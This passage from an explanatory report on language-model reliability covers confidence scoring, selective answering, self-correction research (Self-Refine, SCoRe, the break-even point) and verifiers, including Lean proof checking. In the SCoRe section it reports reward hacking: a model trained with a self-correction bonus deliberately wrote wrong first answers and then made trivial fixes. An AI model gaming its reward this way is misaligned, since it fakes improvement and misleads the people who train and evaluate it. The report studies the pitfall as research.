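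On multiple-choice tests, luck puts a ceiling on the AUROC, which Althoubi derives as follows. Let a model know the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guess the rest, each guess being right with probability c. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Of its right answers, a share K/a comes from knowledge and can outrank every wrong answer. The remaining share, (1 − K)c/a, comes from lucky guesses, which look just like unlucky ones and outrank them only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

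K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA Diamond right. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, more than half of its right answers were luck, and the highest AUROC to expect from any confidence score was 0.735. Its agreement score had an AUROC of 0.605, which is much closer to that ceiling than to a perfect 1.

### Setting a threshold

In selective answering, the scaffold delivers answers whose confidence scores are above a threshold and sends the rest to a stronger model or a person. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 questions and well-calibrated scores. The model is right on 392 of 400 answers at 98% confidence, 270 of 300 at 90%, 140 of 200 at 70% and 40 of 100 at 40%. The AUROC is about 0.83.

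| Lowest confidence delivered | Yield | Wrong answers delivered | Error rate among delivered answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 158 | 15.8% | 0 |
| 70% | 90% | 98 | 10.9% | 40 |
| 90% | 70% | 38 | 5.4% | 180 |
| 98% | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 450 |

Each increase in the threshold withholds more right answers per wrong answer stopped than the one before. The first step withholds 40 right answers to stop 60 wrong ones, and the last withholds 270 to stop 30. Raising the threshold never increases the number of right answers delivered, because it only filters answers the model has already produced.

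InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, reports this pattern in a benchmark of six reliability layers. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy, and the initial extraction limited the yield of the whole pipeline. Deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules, did better than paid models. The article recommends improving the extraction first and replacing generated values with lookups where possible. A lookup adds information that the model's first answer lacked, which rereading the same document often doesn't. The finding about voting can't apply to every task, since voting clearly raised accuracy on the maths benchmarks described earlier. Perhaps maths errors vary more between attempts than errors in reading a record do.

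Someone also has to deal with the answers that the scaffold withholds. *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events* (Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues) describes a system for finding references to suicidal behaviour in Spanish health records. A fast classifier reads each record first and sends it to a larger model or a human reviewer if the classifier's confidence is too low. It sent on only 9% of records, but in a database of two billion that would be 180 million, which the team considers unfeasible to review manually.

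A threshold that works for one model may not work for another, so developers who switch models should expect to set it again. Althoubi fitted his confidence formula on one family of models and applied it to others. The ranking stayed mostly reliable, with an AUROC above 0.8 in five of six transfers, but calibration got worse. A formula fitted on Gemma-3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3 itself.

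### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a way of choosing the threshold so that the expected error stays below a chosen limit. It requires a set of n questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, the developer counts W, the number of wrong answers that the system would have delivered on those questions. If α is the highest acceptable probability that a new question gets a wrong answer, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

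(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the system answers the next question wrongly. With a limit of 5%, the rule rejects the table's 70% threshold, because 99/1,001 is about 9.9%, and accepts the 90% threshold, because 39/1,001 is about 3.9%.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Poor scores make the method withhold more answers, and in the extreme all of them. But the method assumes that the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A law firm that sets its threshold using residential leases and then applies it to commercial ones loses the guarantee. The method also assumes that raising the threshold never increases the error it controls.

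Because of that second assumption, the rule above limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those whose answers the system withholds. Raising the threshold can't increase the number of wrong answers delivered, but it can increase their share of delivered answers if it removes a larger fraction of the right answers than of the wrong ones. In the table, 3.8% of all questions get a wrong answer at the 90% threshold, but 5.4% of the delivered answers are wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average, across possible sets of labelled questions and all kinds of new questions. A system can stay within 5% overall and be wrong far more often on one difficult type of lease.

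### Overconfidence in agents

An agent's confidence estimate has to cover a whole sequence of actions, any of which may fail. Kaddour and colleagues tested such estimates on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. Agents built on three leading models of the time attempted each task. Another agent built on the same model then estimated the probability of success, once from the task and existing code alone and once after reading the proposed fix.

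| Model | Tasks solved | Average success predicted after reading the fix | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after reading the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were heavily overconfident. Seeing the finished fix did not help them tell success from failure and may have made them slightly worse at it, although none of the three differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix reassures the reviewer. In a task on the web browser qutebrowser, the first estimate of success was 45%, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting that it could not look up. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy-looking fix that turned out to fail.

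Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its true success rate. A scaffold that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have cut off many successful runs.

Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's confidence fell about equally on successful fixes (11 percentage points) and failed ones (12 points), and rescaling achieves this kind of general reduction better and more cheaply. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. That difference could be due to chance, but one example shows how such a gain might arise. A fix for the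 OpenLibrary website, which ultimately failed, added a field to a list. The ordinary reviewer gave it 85% confidence. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, found that another function would leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%.

None of these reviewers could run code, because the experiment deliberately withheld test results. The figures therefore measure how well the models judged code by reading it. A reviewer with a working test suite would have much better evidence.

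Newer models can be overconfident too, but they differ widely. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%. A model that reports higher confidence than another can therefore be less accurate. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher on wrong answers. The test used only three texts, chosen because the 17-year-old's was the most formal, so it can't show how overconfident these models are in general.

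*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident because the material they retrieve is noisy. A search may return a page that supports a wrong answer, raising the agent's confidence but not its accuracy.

Some researchers therefore estimate confidence from the whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes predicting success from features such as the model's uncertainty in the early steps and how its confidence changes from step to step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead trains the agent to state its confidence more accurately. The agent attempts each task several times, and training scores the confidence it stated at every step against the final outcome.

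The training uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. Squared error is a standard example. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)^2 + (1 − p)c^2 = (c − p)^2 + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when c equals p. On recorded runs of a small Qwen2.5-7B agent in two text-based game environments and a simulated shop, training raised the AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Most of the gain came from recognising, from the first step, which tasks the agent would fail. The agent remained much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Such a score could help a scaffold decide which tasks to hand to a person, but it would be less help in choosing among several attempts.

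### Mistakes that look certain

All four scores depend on how strongly the model favors its answer, so they fail to catch a mistake it makes every time. If a model misreads the notice clause in every sample, for instance, it will probably give a wrong date with a high token probability, a high stated confidence and a semantic entropy of zero.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't detect misconceptions that a model learned from its training data. It targets confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib acts on sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a different one. Repeated sampling exposes that kind of error.

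*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but errors repeated in every sample stayed as common or became more common. All four types of detection method it tested struggled with the repeated errors. According to Althoubi's account of the study, which drew fifteen samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on the repeated ones.

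Althoubi also cites work by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Some of that agreement came from the position of the answer options, since shuffling them cut the majority answer's accuracy from 50% to 29%. The figures are rough because students on a graduate course did the runs and did not record the exact model version.

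Agreement remains a good signal on average. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it, even though reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often. But an average can obscure the errors that matter most for selective answering. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time on 50 of 1,000 questions, those 50 answers pass even when the threshold is unanimity. If 600 answers pass in total, at least one in twelve is wrong. Conformal risk control with a 3% limit would then withhold every answer, because no agreement threshold removes those 50.

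Detecting such mistakes takes evidence from outside the model. *Too Consistent to Detect* observed that different models often make different consistent errors, and trained a detector that also used a second model's internal activations. This substantially improved detection in three model families, though it is unlikely to help when both models have learned the same mistake.

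## When a model revises its own answer

A scaffold can return a doubtful answer to the model and ask it to find and fix any mistakes. This is called intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new evidence, such as a test result or a web page. The second pass works from the same facts as the first, so it can only help by using them better. It can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and if the model is usually right, there are more answers it could spoil than answers it could correct.

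### Generate, critique, revise

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version of the loop, which uses one model and three prompts. The model writes an answer in response to the first prompt. In response to the second, it criticises that answer in specific terms that it can act on. In response to the third, it tries to improve the answer using the criticism. The scaffold repeats the last two steps, up to four times in the paper's experiments, until the criticism includes a signal to stop. The revision prompt contains all the earlier versions and criticisms so that the model doesn't repeat a mistake. In one example, the model added the numbers from 1 to N with a loop, criticised the loop as slow, and replaced it with the formula N(N + 1)/2.

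"Self-Refine" reports an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks when GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 criticised and revised their own answers. The gains were largest on open-ended writing. On a task that required fitting 20 to 30 given words into a sentence, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%. On maths problems it rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT reviewed its own maths answers, its feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although about a quarter of the answers were wrong. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain in maths exceeded 5 points.

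*Reflexion* (2023) applies a similar idea to agents that try a task repeatedly. After each attempt, the environment returns a signal such as success or failure. The agent writes a short account of what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised the success rate by 22 percentage points on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based game. This is not intrinsic self-correction, because the agent gets new information from the signal.

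### Gains that relied on the answer key

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the reported gains in reasoning came from information that a deployed system wouldn't have. In the earlier experiments, the scaffold compared each answer with the answer key and stopped revising once the answer was right, so revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Huang's team repeated the experiments with and without the key, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

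| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two revisions, stopping when the key shows the answer is right | Two rounds of revision without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Even random guessing would do well with the answer key. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that used the key to find wrong answers and replaced each with a guess among the other four would fix a quarter of the errors on average. A second guess, among the remaining three, would fix a third of the rest. Accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as high as GPT-3.5 got by criticising its own answers.

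Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it did change an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. It changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the wrong options often look relevant, so a prompt to look for problems pushes the model towards one of them. They tried three wordings of that prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy on either benchmark.

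They also found that some of the gains from revision came from an incomplete first prompt. In one task, the model had to fit given words into a sentence, and the feedback prompt stated the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When they reran the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they moved the full requirements into the first prompt, the model's first answer scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

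Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found weak first prompts in many other papers. Kamoi told Communications of the ACM, in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, that the bottleneck is detecting the error, and that the successes often involved tasks where a wrong answer was easy to recognise. Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *FINLFQA*, which tested long answers about company accounts. Repeated refinement by models such as GPT-4o helped only when the models received outside feedback.

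### The break-even point

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on the initial accuracy, a, and two rates. The recovery rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right. The harm rate, h, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After revision, the right answers are those that survived, a(1 − h), plus those gained, (1 − a)r. Subtracting a gives

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah.

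The change is zero when a equals

r / (r + h).

This is the break-even accuracy. With those two rates, revision helps a model that starts below it and hurts one that starts above it.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports the counts needed to calculate this for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The model first answered 2,921 questions correctly, or 89.3%. Revision corrected 122 of the 349 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and spoiled 159 of the right ones, a harm rate of 5.4%. The break-even accuracy is therefore 0.350/(0.350 + 0.054), or about 87%. The model's initial accuracy was just above this, so revision lowered it by 1.1 percentage points, even though revision was over six times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

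Llama-3.1-8B had the same 35.0% recovery rate on GSM8K but a much higher harm rate of 19.1%. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it started at only 17.4%.

The more accurate a model is, therefore, the higher its recovery rate must be relative to its harm rate for revision to break even. At 50% accuracy, the two rates only have to be equal, as they roughly were in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's test of an instruction to reconsider. At 90%, the recovery rate has to be nine times the harm rate, and at 95%, nineteen times.

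A model's break-even point varies with the questions and the prompt, because both rates do. The few errors that a strong model makes may also be harder to fix than a weak model's errors. If both rates stayed the same from round to round, repeated revision would move accuracy towards the break-even point, whether it started above or below.

### Results from 29 models

Zhang compared initial and revised answers from 29 open models with up to 123 billion parameters on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, in which models judge whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The largest gain was 27.6 points, for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause.

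Some of the largest changes in accuracy probably have little to do with finding mistakes. Three models had exactly the same initial accuracy on Corr2Cause, 84.77%, which suggests that they gave the more common answer to every question. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% after revising its answers, just below that level, so it may have moved towards the same default answer. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, well below what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. Answers that the scoring program can't read count as wrong, so a formatting failure may explain much of that fall.

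The first answers on GSM8K were also surprisingly poor. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, got 45.9% right, while GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% in the 2023 experiments. In some of the study's setups, the prompt called for only an answer or the model had little room to reason. There, revision may have helped mainly by giving the model another chance to work through the problem, much as it made up for weak first prompts in earlier research.

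Zhang tested how wording affects revision by giving 11 models five different instructions for revising the same initial BoolQ answers. One neutral instruction told the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pressed the model to keep its answer, and two pressed it to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five instructions, but least with the neutral one. The more forceful instructions to switch corrected more wrong answers, but they made even more right answers wrong.

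The way a scaffold applies a revision can also determine the result. OLMo-3-7B got the same 533 GSM8K problems right before and after revision. The scaffold kept the original answer unless the model's output included an explicit request to change it, and it recorded no such changes, so the result may not reflect stable judgement. For another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about half of the first reasoning traces ran out of tokens. Zhang warns that the results for that model compare truncated reasoning with truncated reasoning. The study also left out commercial frontier models and used no difficult recent benchmark.

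### Choosing which answers to revise

A scaffold that revised only wrong answers would have a harm rate of zero. Zhang tested a learned gate that uses features of the first answer, such as its token probabilities, length and format, to predict whether revision will help. The results were mixed. On BoolQ, revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but gated revision raised it to 86.0%. On GSM8K, the gate added only 0.6 points to Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point gain from revising everything. On Corr2Cause, the gate kept Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, although revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%.

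For each of the 82 combinations, Zhang also chose one policy, which was to keep every answer, revise every answer or use the gate. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in ten combinations. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questions separate from the ones used to tune it.

Low confidence alone is a poor reason to revise an answer, since a model may do no better on the second attempt. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) tested this with three code-writing models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Each model's uncertainty was estimated from its internal activations, and the model generated a new program when uncertainty was high. In every configuration, this lowered the share of programs that passed their tests, by 3.2 to 9.7 percentage points, because the new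 programs tended to replace ones that already worked. Revision helped reliably only when the model saw test results.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to fix a mistake because it can't recognise it, or because it doesn't look for mistakes in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by inserting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. For example, when its reply began by saying that 1 + 1 is 3, one model ended the reply without comment, but when the user wrote the same thing, it explained that the answer is 2.

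The tests ranged from 286 trivial questions to 448 maths problems with errors that language models had made in practice. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message).

A blind spot of zero means the model does equally well in both cases. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. If a model with that average reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error came from the user, it would do so only about 28% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Two commercial models also had blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

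Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary training conversations mostly show polished answers, and at least half contain no phrase such as "Wait" or "Hold on" that might signal a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such phrases in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and a few did slightly better on errors in their own text than on errors in other text.

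Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off answered correctly 11.7% of the time, and 86.8% once the scaffold added "Wait", compared with 84.3% with reasoning switched on. The word adds no information about the problem, so the model must already have been able to solve it.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found less of a problem. All the models tested could recover from errors planted in their reasoning, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B did about as well on MATH-500 as QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model. This is compatible with Tsui's finding, since a model can fix many of its own errors and still fix more of someone else's. Tsui measured a blind spot of between 32% and 69% for Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the dataset.

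The planted errors also make the problem look easier to solve than it is. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as a user's, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing the apparent author isn't enough for most natural mistakes. Every item in the main test contains an error, so the results don't show how often models would change right answers to wrong ones. A scaffold that adds "Wait" to every answer might prompt such changes, and whether accuracy rose would again depend on the break-even point.

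### Training a model to revise

A model can learn to revise its answers without lowering its overall accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on competition maths fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After they trained it with their method, SCoRe, its accuracy was 60.0% on first answers and 64.4% after revision.

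Most of the improvement came from a drop in the harm rate, as defined above, from 30% to 2.3%. The recovery rate rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. The break-even accuracy therefore rose from 24% to 86%. The model's accuracy was far above the break-even point before training and well below it afterwards.

Kumar and colleagues first tried two simpler training methods, and both failed. When they trained the model to imitate successful corrections, it learned to make few changes, and the corrections it did learn suited the original model's mistakes better than the mistakes it made after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because a model can earn full reward for its second answer either by fixing a poor first answer or by giving its best answer at once and repeating it. The second strategy is easier to learn, so the model stopped changing its answers.

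SCoRe avoids this by training in two stages. The first stage rewards a right second answer but penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model, so it has to learn to improve them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second one. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the bonus is

α × (score of second answer − score of first answer),

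where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Fixing a wrong answer earns a bonus of α, and spoiling a right one costs α.

The bonus could teach a model to give a wrong first answer on purpose and then fix it. Two right answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, which is more when α is above 1. Gemini's results showed no sign of this behavior, since its first answers became more accurate. But *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports it from training models that read images and write both answers in one reply. With a reward for self-correction, the model wrote wrong first answers even when its reasoning was right, then made a trivial correction. This eventually made its reasoning worse.

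Revision also has to improve accuracy more than spending the same computation on more samples, and with the SCoRe model it did. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting over 32 independent samples raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 samples and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

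Another approach is to hide the first answer when the model tries again. In a pilot experiment, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that models were more likely to repeat a wrong answer if they could see their earlier solution. In *CURE*, they trained a model to judge its solution and write a general hint for solving the problem. The model then tries again with only the problem and the hint. Training rewards a hint according to how often the new attempts succeed. On the 2025 AIME, a maths competition for secondary school students, the second attempt added 2.8 points, and further rounds brought the total gain to 4.2. The two models they trained had only 4 and 7 billion parameters.

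*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) concludes from research on SCoRe and similar methods that feedback on outcomes is what makes them work. During training, the model learns from an answer key which kinds of changes tend to turn wrong answers into right ones. It can then use that knowledge when it revises an answer, even though it gets no new evidence about the particular question.

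### Newer models and easier checks

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested more recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They chose tasks on which a second pass seemed likely to help. One was satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires working through the formula. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. The rates in this table are calculated from the counts they report.

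| Model and task | First answer | Revised answer | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
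| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% | 22% |

Revision worked best on SAT, where the model can check its answer against the formula in the prompt. The check uses no outside information, but it can reveal something the first answer missed, such as a clause that the answer makes false. Revision also tended to help more on the BIG-Bench Extra Hard sub-tasks that two other language models had rated as easier to verify.

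DeepSeek's gain on Humanity's Last Exam seems to have a different cause. Revision overturned almost two thirds of its right answers, but accuracy still rose by 6.5 points because so few of its first answers were right. The benchmark's makers selected questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so a model's first choice may be an attractive wrong option, and changing it can help even if the model hasn't found an error. Accuracy would fall sharply if DeepSeek changed its answers at the same rates on a benchmark where it was usually right.

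Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after revision in the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the first one was good. Stav and colleagues suggest that developers could treat such a high rate of change as a sign that the revision prompt needs adjusting.

Revision can lower accuracy even when answers are easy to check. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several revision methods on the Game of 24, where the task is to make 24 from four given numbers and anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. The loop from Madaan and colleagues lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 from 84.7% to 52.0% and left another reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, unchanged at 86.7%. A method that generated a checklist of yes-or-no questions took o3-mini from 86.7% to zero, which suggests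 that the revised answers no longer had the required form.

Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model describe the problem's variables, constraints and general task type before revising its answer. On the Game of 24, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 38.8% to 87.8%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 84.7% to 85.7%. The smaller model had far more errors to fix, and reasoning models may already work out a problem's structure before they answer.

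Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the strongest model in any of these studies. Revision raised its accuracy from 97% to 100% on SAT and by 1 to 1.5 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It was fairly safe, with harm rates of zero to 3.5% on these tasks, but had little left to improve. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer, so we can't tell from their results whether voting with the same amount of computation would have raised accuracy more.

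## Separate verifiers: tests, tools and other models

A scaffold can pass a model's answer to a separate verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a second model, instead of asking the model to review its own answer. The usual argument for this is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a verifier makes fewer mistakes than the model it checks, and discarding the answers it rejects leaves a more accurate set. How well each step holds depends on the kind of answer.

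### Is checking easier than producing?

Answers are often harder to produce than to check because producing them requires a search. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes many attempts by hand, but checking that 89 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone with a verifier can also produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference is how much work the search takes. No one knows whether some method can always avoid that search, which is the P versus NP question.

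Formal proofs, in which every step is written in a logical language, are the clearest example of answers that are easier to check than to find. Finding a proof may take years, but a program can check each step against fixed rules. Computer programs are a weaker example, because although it is easy to run one on a single input and look at the output, showing that it works on every input can be harder than writing it.

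Checking a factual claim relies on recognising the fact rather than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answers themselves, and they kept this ability better during later training on unrelated facts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar gap on old share prices and basketball scores. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer while still accepting both versions as correct, so a verifier that did the same would approve out-of-date answers.

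A business plan is even harder to check. A reader can find an arithmetic mistake in a plan for a bakery much faster than she could write the plan. But the plan doesn't contain the evidence on whether enough customers will come, so judging that well may be as hard as writing a good plan. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes the verifier in such fields as an approximate judgement of quality. Using it to select answers raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct result.

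### Does the verifier make fewer mistakes?

Even where checking an answer is easier than producing one, the verifier may make more mistakes than the model. The wrong answers it checks are ones the model accepted, and a verifier with similar training may accept them too. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, agents that read code fixes without running them could barely tell working fixes from broken ones.

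A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof. A test suite's error rate depends on what its tests cover, and a fact-checker's error rate depends on its sources and how well it reads them. Nobody can measure the error rate of a verifier for business plans until some of the plans it approved and some it rejected have been tried, which may take years.

Filtering doesn't actually require the verifier to be more accurate than the model. It only requires the verifier to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Let a be the share of candidates that are right, t the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and f its false-accept rate. The yield is at + (1 − a)f, and by Bayes' rule the share of returned answers that are right is

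at / (at + (1 − a)f).

Suppose 80 of 100 candidate answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It returns 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, a yield of 78%. About 92% of the returned answers (72/78) are right. The verifier withholds 8 right answers and 14 wrong ones.

The same result follows from the odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. Acceptance multiplies them by t/f, which is 3 here, to give 12 to 1. Filtering raises accuracy whenever t/f is above 1, and raises it more when the ratio is higher. A second check multiplies the odds by its own ratio only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's.

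If the same verifier checks a model that is right 95% of the time, it misjudges 11% of the answers, more than twice the model's own error rate. Filtering still raises the accuracy of the returned answers to 98.3%. But this may be a poor trade, because for every 100 candidates, the verifier withholds 9.5 right answers to stop 3.5 wrong ones.

A scaffold can also replace a rejected answer with a new attempt. If every attempt at every task had an 80% chance of being right, retrying until the verifier accepted an answer would give 92% accuracy across all tasks, after an average of about 1.3 attempts per task. If the model instead always solves 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, retrying doesn't improve accuracy. A verifier that judges each attempt independently will eventually accept a wrong answer to every task the model can't solve, so accuracy stays at 80%. Limiting the number of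 retries prevents some of these errors.

### Proof checkers

The ratio t/f tends to be highest when the verifier has evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Proof checkers rank first by this standard, followed by test suites, retrieved sources and model judges. This order is rough because it depends on the task. For example, a proof checker can't determine whether a lease has been amended.

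Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge published no human-readable version because written ones ran to more than 250,000 pages, more than readers could realistically have checked themselves.

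The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, based on four checks. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

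The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to check that this statement matches the theorem they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version about all natural numbers is false, because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, and it has no valid proof. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a proof of it.

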